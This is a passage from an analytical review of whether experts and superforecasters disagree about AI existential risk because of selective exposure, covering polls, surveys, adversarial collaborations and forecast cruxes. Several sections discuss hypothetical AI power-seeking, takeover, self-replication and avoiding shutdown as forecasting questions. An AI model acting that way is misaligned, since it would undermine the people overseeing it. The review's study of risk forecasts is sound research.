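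*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, reports a case in which the two sides converged. Both accepted that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, but they disputed whether people do so even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. An AI model organised the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. The two experiments found the extra overestimation, and after seeing the results the two camps became closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses. Replication Index's critical blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it argues that the few existing collaborations show that the method does not overcome human biases, and that opponents often agree only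 that "more research is needed".

The opponents in that dispute had an experiment that bore directly on their disagreement and produced an answer before the project ended. The AI participants had only arguments, existing facts and a few weeks of news, so a narrowing of 8% is unremarkable.

These comparisons do not settle how strongly the lack of convergence counts against selective exposure. Rival specialists usually know each other's published work well and still tend to keep their theories, so people can easily fail to converge when exposure is not the problem. But none of the collaborations involved a dispute known to have come from one-sided exposure, so they are a poor guide to how far people in such a dispute would move. Giving the arguments about AI risk to people who had not heard them before would provide better evidence.

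## Other studies of what exposure to AI risk arguments does

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on whether advanced AI will destroy humanity. Some had heard little about the subject before, so the lecture was closer to a test of first exposure than either of the institute's exercises. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

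*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event at which Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees answered an anonymous poll on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine people answered both times.

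The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which exaggerates the change because the bands are so wide. Using the middle of each band, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. The less they had known beforehand, the more they moved:

| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
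|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

For someone who starts near 50%, a rise of 12 points is about 0.5 in log-odds. That shift, after attendees had listened for an hour, is larger than the shift in either camp's median over eight weeks in 2023, but less than a tenth of the distance between the two camps.

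The poll had no control group and no follow-up, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The speaker and the moderator also co-wrote the paper. Even before Soares spoke, the audience was unusually concerned about AI risk. 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given on a similar question in 2023. The poll could hardly have detected a change of mind in a strong skeptic, because its lowest band was "under 5%" and a move from 0.1% to 4% would have counted as no change.

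### AI experts who don't know the safety literature

Many people who build AI systems have had little contact with the case for worrying about them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Field asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it.)

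People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

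Selective exposure would produce this pattern, because an engineer whose colleagues never discuss AI safety won't learn its vocabulary or hear its arguments. The opposite explanation fits equally well, because someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about the danger and learns the vocabulary that way. A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the exposure or the worry came first.

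The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and a few people may account for much of that. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. Their published averages are consistent with a group of seven people. When asked on a five-point scale whether the risks are overstated, they disagreed more strongly than the academics (1.57 against 3.27). They had also chosen to work on safety, so their concern may well have come before much of their reading.

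Whether people know a term is also a poor measure of whether they understand the idea. Just over half of the participants agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. That is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of them barely knew the phrase. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Safety researchers could be too worried because they don't know enough engineering, just as engineers could be complacent because they don't know the safety literature.

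Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. A computer assigned each of them one of four passages at random:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies
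- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a Wired article about AI that did not mention existential risk, for comparison

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Field thinks the result shows that the two sides' worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that skeptics are mainly unfamiliar with the research, because unfamiliar people should be the easiest to persuade. Both could be true if a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is too little to change their minds. Some participants, though, had clearly understood their passage and rejected it. More of the same evidence would not have persuaded one participant, who complained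 that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph and added that anyone who could predict the future that way would be a rich investor.

### Superforecasters who read the whole case

In a much more thorough exercise that began in 2022, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, had superforecasters review the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and put a probability on each of its premises. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, supported the review with a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters filled in a questionnaire very similar to the one for the report's other reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which invited those reviewers to email or call Carlsmith while reading. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and could update their forecasts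 a last time in May 2023.

Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 80% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
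| Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe ones will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All of the above | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. So the superforecasters accepted that dangerous systems are feasible, tempting to build and hard to make safe, but gave very low odds that such systems would defeat humanity. People who had never heard why alignment is difficult would not answer like this. The superforecasters might still have missed good arguments about the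 later premises, but they had just read a long report that made the case for all six.

One of the later steps is whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this is largely a question of ethics, so it is hardly a forecast. If the superforecasters had agreed with him on that premise alone, the product of their six answers would have more than doubled.

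The superforecasters' overall figure also depended on how Good Judgment asked for it. Multiplying their six answers gives 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it did arrive by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe. The later deadline explains some of the difference, but the spread from 0.2% to 2.4% is wider than the fivefold gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith.

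Nobody recorded what these superforecasters believed before they read the report, so the project cannot show whether it changed their beliefs. Afterwards, their estimates of the risk were well below those of the concerned camp in the institute's 2023 study.

Carlsmith read arguments from the other side and lowered his estimate only a little. The written reviews had not changed his mind, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, their lower numbers had to make him less confident.

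Carlsmith thinks much of the disagreement comes down to "how much weight do you give to various considerations", and less to which considerations people know about. If selective exposure explained the present dispute, we would expect the opposite. He also thinks such weights are harder to argue about, and that good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in judging them. But years among like-minded colleagues may have shaped those weights.

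### Two schools that expect the same next few years

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. That month, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Kapoor and Larsen spent two days that July at a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

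Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he and the two teams revised until it represented everyone's views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams and Carlini agreed on eleven points. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and thought it would probably match expert humans on most existing benchmarks within a few years while still making mistakes on everyday tasks. They regarded alignment as unsolved, opposed giving current AI systems control of critical infrastructure, and wanted independent audits and whistleblower protections. They also agreed that a rapid, secret acceleration of AI research inside a company would be dangerous.

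Two of the points concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both teams accepted that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade, but they disagreed about whether it will arrive that soon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Kapoor and Narayanan thought humans would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The teams also disagreed about whether people could keep very capable AI under control without solving alignment. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which is on the *AI 2027* side, rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress.

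The statement sets out what the two teams agreed on but does not track how far either had moved towards the other, so it does not measure convergence. The *AI 2027* writers had pushed their median dates back by two to four years since April, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model rather than to their opponents.

The statement adds a reason why well-informed people might not converge. Both teams knew each other's work and expected much the same from the next few years. If two theories predict the same events, the likelihood ratio for those events is close to 1, so shared news of them will not bring the theories' supporters together. Kapoor and Narayanan had suggested another reason in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where one heading reads "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

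The two teams said they were still working together on measures that would tell their two futures apart. Kapoor and Narayanan have since started CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, messy, real-world tasks. Princeton BCF's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists the 17 people behind CRUX's first paper, and none of them wrote *AI 2027*. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that in CRUX's second study, the researchers logged their own predictions before the agents ran. This is a good practice from adversarial collaboration, but CRUX does it without the opposing team.

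### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

None of this work on AI combines random assignment with weeks of exposure. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did both in a study of American television news. In 2020 they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little of its more liberal rivals. From these they recruited 763 people who were willing to watch some CNN. The participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives and watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

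In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid 304 randomly chosen regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* explains that the other 459 carried on as before. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours a week for four weeks, or about 23 hours. The researchers checked their attention with short quizzes on the programmes, and the viewers answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

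In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the researchers said these viewers had learned from what they heard. The researchers had half expected them to dismiss all of it. Compared with the unpaid group, the CNN viewers were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and less likely to think that Donald Trump's campaign was taking proper precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies. They also became more likely to agree that Fox would not report it if Trump did something bad.

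Their broader political loyalties hardly changed. Their ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted. Lempinen adds that their views on policing, race and climate change stayed largely the same. The *Journal of Politics* published the study in 2025. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the study, describes the moderation as limited to the topics CNN covered.

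Because they had a control group, the researchers could show that one-sided viewing had caused some of these people's beliefs. But it explained their beliefs about particular facts much better than which side they were on. If AI risk works similarly, a skeptic might learn a good deal about AI systems from the concerned camp and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. The comparison is limited, because CNN was reporting recent events that Fox had left out, whereas the AI camps argue mostly about how to interpret facts that both can look up.

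Two months after the payments stopped, most participants had gone back to watching Fox and, by Lempinen's account, had almost completely returned to their old opinions. Kalla was more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine, where he called the later data inconclusive. If the opinions did fade, the most likely reason is that Fox was showing them the same material again. The researchers argue that partisan channels "replenish" their viewers' beliefs, so a belief may depend as much on recent viewing as on what someone learned years ago.

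This matters for the 2023 study because its participants stayed in their usual surroundings. The median concerned participant spent about four hours a week on the project, and presumably spent most of the rest of the working week with the same colleagues as before. Similarly, Broockman and Kalla did not tell the Fox viewers to stop watching Fox, and Truth or Fiction notes that the viewers could record its programmes for later. Both groups added the other side's material to what they usually read or watched, and may not have replaced much of it.

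### Why newcomers seem to move more

The simplest explanation is that an argument changes a person's estimate only once. The Harvard attendees who knew a great deal would already have adjusted their estimates for most of what Soares said, so he could change little. The same would be true of many participants in the 2023 study, especially the skeptics, who had been through the XPT. They may have changed their estimates years earlier, when nobody was recording them.

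But people can also keep their views because they have stopped considering the question. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of tasks meant to make distant policy risks feel personal, groups participants who say "my mind was made up" with those who say "nothing here was new to me", since neither are likely to change their views much. The distinction matters for selective exposure. If nothing in the AI exercises was new to the participants, arguments they hadn't heard cannot explain why they still disagree. If their minds were made up, the exercises mainly tested their willingness to change, and not having heard the same arguments may have led them to disagree in the first place.

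Experts also know more replies to the arguments. A newcomer who hears that an AI system would resist being switched off may have no answer ready, while a specialist can think of several and knows how the other side responds to each. This would make experts harder to persuade even with an argument they hadn't met before. But people aren't necessarily easy to persuade just because an argument is new to them. Most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's study were new to the safety literature, and the passages they read barely changed their views. They had less time with the arguments than the Harvard audience and no speaker to question, but they also had a view of how AI works from their profession, which gave them grounds for objecting.

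Newcomers may instead move more because their opinions are less stable, and they may soon move back. The Harvard figures are weak evidence for this. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much attendees already knew and how worried they were when they arrived, but after the talk, newcomers were more worried than people who had already heard a great deal. If a first encounter with the arguments typically added a lasting 12 points, the people who had heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, unless they had started out less worried.

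Self-selection could also explain this, because people who knew little about AI risk probably came to a talk with that title only if the idea already troubled them. Polling the same newcomers again six months later would help settle the question.

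## Near-term questions expected to change minds, and how events have resolved them

If the camps disagree mainly because each lacks information the other has, some obtainable information should bring them together. The 2023 study was largely a search for such information. Participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, estimated the probability of each, and forecast how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the crux did not happen. These forecasts show what participants thought would change their minds, and events have since begun to provide evidence on some of the questions.

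### How much an answer would tell one person

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by probability, her two possible later estimates average 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, her current estimate. The same holds for any consistent forecaster and any crux. If she expected her estimate to fall on average, she would already have a reason to lower it.

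Rosenberg and colleagues measure the size of a change from an old estimate p to a new estimate r with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(r, p) = r × log(r/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

It comes from a scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. D is the improvement she can expect in that score by switching from p to r, if r is right. The VOI is the average of D over the two possible answers. With logarithms to base 10, the example works out as follows:

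| Answer | Chance | New estimate | Change | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | −18.8 points | 0.0536 |
| It does not happen | 80% | 29.7% | +4.7 points | 0.0025 |

The VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. An oracle that told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.244, so the crux's VOI is about 5% of the oracle's. This percentage makes the camps easier to compare, because a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% is already so sure of the answer that even the oracle's VOI would be only 0.0034.

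The example is typical of the best the study found. The single most informative question was 5.3% as informative as an oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. Those figures are probably too high, because they take each person's best result from more than 30 questions. Most of the questions got about ten minutes' thought, and a careless answer that happened to imply a big change would be counted as that person's best.

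Many questions had zero value of information for many people, because neither answer would have changed their forecast of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, for example, the skeptic Eve put the risk at 3% and gave a crux about AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance of resolving yes. She would have stayed at 3% either way.

### What it takes for two people to converge

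Two people can learn a great deal from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) therefore measures how much they should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. It is negative if they should expect to disagree more.

To illustrate a good shared crux, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice is 99% sure AGI will arrive and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both would put the chance of doom at 60% if it arrived. If it didn't, Alice would still say 60% and Bob would say 0.4%. Overall, Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, a gap of 59 points. The gap would close if AGI arrived and widen slightly to 59.6 points if it didn't. The researchers combine Alice's and Bob's probabilities of AGI by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 50%. The expected gap is therefore about 30 points, half the original.

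Alice and Bob disagree about whether AGI is coming, and that disagreement is what makes the crux work. If two people consider a crux equally likely, they cannot expect it to shrink the gap between their probabilities. Let q be the chance they both give it. Write a₁ and a₀ for the concerned person's estimates if it happens and if it does not, and b₁ and b₀ for the skeptic's. Each person's present estimate is the average of their later ones:

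- a = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀
- b = q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₀

Subtracting one line from the other gives

a − b = q × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q) × (a₀ − b₀)

So the present gap is the average of the two possible later gaps. If the concerned person's forecast stays above the skeptic's either way, the expected disagreement equals the present one. If the crux might make them swap places, the expected disagreement is larger, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average but both count as disagreement.

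For example, the concerned forecaster is at 25%, which is 24.9 points above a skeptic who stays at 0.1% whatever happens. That gap has a 20% chance of falling to 6.1 points and an 80% chance of growing to 29.6 points, so the expected gap is still 24.9 points.

VOD measures disagreement differently, as D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. The same result holds because KL divergence is jointly convex, meaning that the divergence between two averages is never more than the average of the divergences. VOD can therefore be positive only if the two people give the crux different probabilities. This condition doesn't hold when disagreement is measured by the log-odds gap alone, though in this example the expected gap falls only slightly, from 5.81 to 5.67.

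When only one camp has learned a fact, that fact is an extreme case of a crux to which the camps assign different probabilities, since the camp that knows it assigns 100%. If selective exposure to information divides the camps, they should disagree a good deal about what is true or likely, but agree about what it would mean if it were true.

### The best shared crux

One question the camps disagreed on was whether METR, or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic gave it 1%. It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting a quick and a detailed version of the question together.

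Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all the pairs by how much this question would help them, and the pair in the middle was Yael and Blake:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptical) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the METR finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

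The researchers calculate that learning the answer would cut the gap from 22.7 points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. They took this percentage from the fall in their KL measure and applied it to the gap in points. Directly averaging the gaps that would follow each answer, using the pair's combined chance of 22%, gives 21.7 points.

Even this small narrowing depends on whose probability one uses. The expected gap falls to 20.9 points with Blake's 15% but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%. So Blake should expect the question to bring Yael closer, while Yael should expect no change.

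Most of the expected convergence would come from concerned participants becoming a little less worried if METR does not find these abilities. If METR did find them, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but skeptics thought this so unlikely that it adds little to the expected convergence.

Even if selective exposure explained the camps' whole disagreement about what METR would find, most of the gap between them over the risk itself would remain. The median skeptic would put the risk at 1% if METR found the abilities and at 0.1% if it did not. A skeptic with those views who came to agree with the concerned camp that METR had a 25% chance of finding them would move to 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.33%. That would close about a fifth of the gap in log-odds, but only about 1% of it in percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different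 people.

Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. James, a skeptic, thought that AI systems might only barely have the three abilities, and that the news would lead people to work harder on safety. Xander, from the concerned camp, would have given an estimate ten points higher because dangerous AI would be closer. Zoe, also concerned, would have become a bit less worried because the finding would show that the people testing AI systems were doing their job well.

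### Different questions for different camps

The two camps' lists of the five most informative questions for 2030 had no questions in common. Apart from questions about the opinions of people they trusted, the concerned participants cared most about war between major powers, the METR tests and whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The skeptics wanted to know whether a technology able to kill everyone was on its way, whether an AI system would interfere in an election on its own, and whether developers would have to shut down a system that was seeking power. They doubted that AI could or would kill everyone, so these events would have proved them wrong.

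The median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance that the alignment problem would be solved. A solution would have lowered the concerned group's median estimate of AI risk to 2% and left the skeptics' median unchanged.

Some popular topics had no value for the median participant in either camp. These included faster economic growth in the US by 2030, a partisan split over AI, and a law requiring tests before companies release AI systems. Growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would have mattered a great deal to the concerned camp, but people disagreed about whether it would be reassuring. Across both camps, ten people would have become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

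Participants often disagreed about how to interpret events, even within the same camp. This counts against the idea that the camps differ only in what they have seen, though years of reading different things may have led them to interpret events differently.

The lack of a strong shared crux is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants could ask only about things they had thought of, so someone who had never encountered an important argument couldn't name it as a crux. The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much change they could consistently expect. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

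The concerned camp expected the skeptics to learn much more than the skeptics themselves expected to. When the researchers recalculated the skeptics' VOI for the METR question using the concerned camp's probabilities, the median rose about 120-fold. If the concerned camp is right about the next few years, the skeptics will be more surprised than their own answers suggest.

Lawsen suggested to the researchers that people may also answer the same question differently because they imagine different events. If the question supposes that an AI system resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it holding out against a government, while a skeptic may picture a technicality that just satisfies the wording. If such an event happened and everyone knew the details, the two might end up closer than their forecasts suggest.

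### Better questions, and whether forecasters know their own cruxes

The 2023 participants might have missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person named events that would considerably change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then further events that would matter if the first ones happened, which produced a branching tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how they would react to each.

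The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

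But that question was worth only 3.6% of an oracle on average, and the best question for any date was worth 6.3%. So the better questions did not identify near-term information that would settle the matter for these superforecasters. As in 2023, the two groups seemed to find different information useful. Both found concrete harms informative, but the superforecasters cared less than the experts about whether researchers had aligned AI. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence, because the samples were small and all the experts were concerned while all the superforecasters were fairly skeptical. The study therefore can't separate the effect of people's profession from the effect of their view of the risk.

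All these results rely on people knowing what would change their minds. In 2023, several concerned participants expected policy to make little difference and then lowered their estimates because of policy. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar problem in language models. The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, many times each. They counted a factual question as a crux if separate forecasts of the same event disagreed on it and the answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to predict the cruxes in advance.

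The predictions were poor. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but its forecasts differed over points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. To score the predictions, the researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. The overlap was smaller than when they randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual". Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, but still missed many that appeared only when the researchers compared several forecasts.

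Reber and colleagues also describe CruxBench, a separate test in which a model names a crux and is scored by how far the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, slightly above the 0.007 from picking a moment at random.

The basketball result raises doubts about any method that asks forecasters to name their cruxes, because the model had read all the scouting reports that its forecasts drew on and still couldn't predict where they would disagree. The result may not apply to people, and the human participants had weeks to examine their reasoning. Still, the surest way to learn whether information changes people's minds is to check their views after they receive it.

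### The first forecasts to resolve

Public events expose both camps to the same evidence without anyone having to arrange it. Since 2022, both have seen AI systems improve much faster than most of their members expected.

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned the abilities of AI systems: their scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

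| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but they are far from independent, since the same general progress lay behind all of them. If they were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1. The true figure is much lower, and could be as low as the 2 or 4 to 1 that a single result provides.

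Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts tended to expect faster change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

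The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The test is weak, because many of the questions were about things that hardly changed, and individual forecasters did no better than if they had always predicted no change. Still, neither camp can use this result to claim that it has the better forecasters.

The superforecasters made larger errors on AI than the experts did, as we would expect if they knew less about how fast the field was moving. If so, different exposure affected forecasts of AI progress, but it affects the dispute over risk only if expecting faster progress makes people more worried. The 2023 participants mostly thought it would not. For example, an AI able to write 10,000 lines of code without a bug would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate of the risk.

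### How estimates moved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute started a survey that shows how forecasters have responded to AI's progress since then. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month. The experts include economists and other specialists as well as computer scientists, so they are not a sample of the concerned camp.

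In the spring of 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040. The scale gives 7 to a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 to a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 to something like the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of those who took part both times, who included 264 experts and superforecasters:

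| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap more than halved in nine months because the superforecasters' estimates rose about twice as much as the experts'. We would expect this pattern if the superforecasters had underestimated AI more and both groups then saw the same evidence. The result shows that superforecasters respond to evidence about AI, which makes it harder to attribute their low risk estimates to stubbornness. But the survey has no group that missed the news, so it can't show that the news caused the change.

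By 2026, the superforecasters expected some things sooner than the experts did. Their median year for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. When the survey opened in April, the best AI could do only 1.5-hour tasks that reliably, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark with a result of 3.1 hours, which nearly matched the experts' year-end forecast.

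Both groups put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median year is 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts.

For the AGI question, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so their answers are predictions of other people's opinions. Answers to questions worded this way are easy to misreport. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the blogger titotal with explaining an error of this kind in the panel's first results. The institute then corrected the error.

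The panel has come closest to the original dispute in a survey from May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Both groups therefore think serious harm is likely, and the superforecasters are if anything slightly more pessimistic.

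The survey also asked how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert answered 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is fast. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave 12% for the same kind of event, without any condition. The new panel is broader, so the lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried. They also do not show whether the superforecasters have moved towards the experts on catastrophe, as they have on the importance of AI.

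Judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the forecasters' written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill as many as 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. Each forecast assumed a given pace of progress, so news about the pace would not settle this dispute.

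### Where the main cruxes stand

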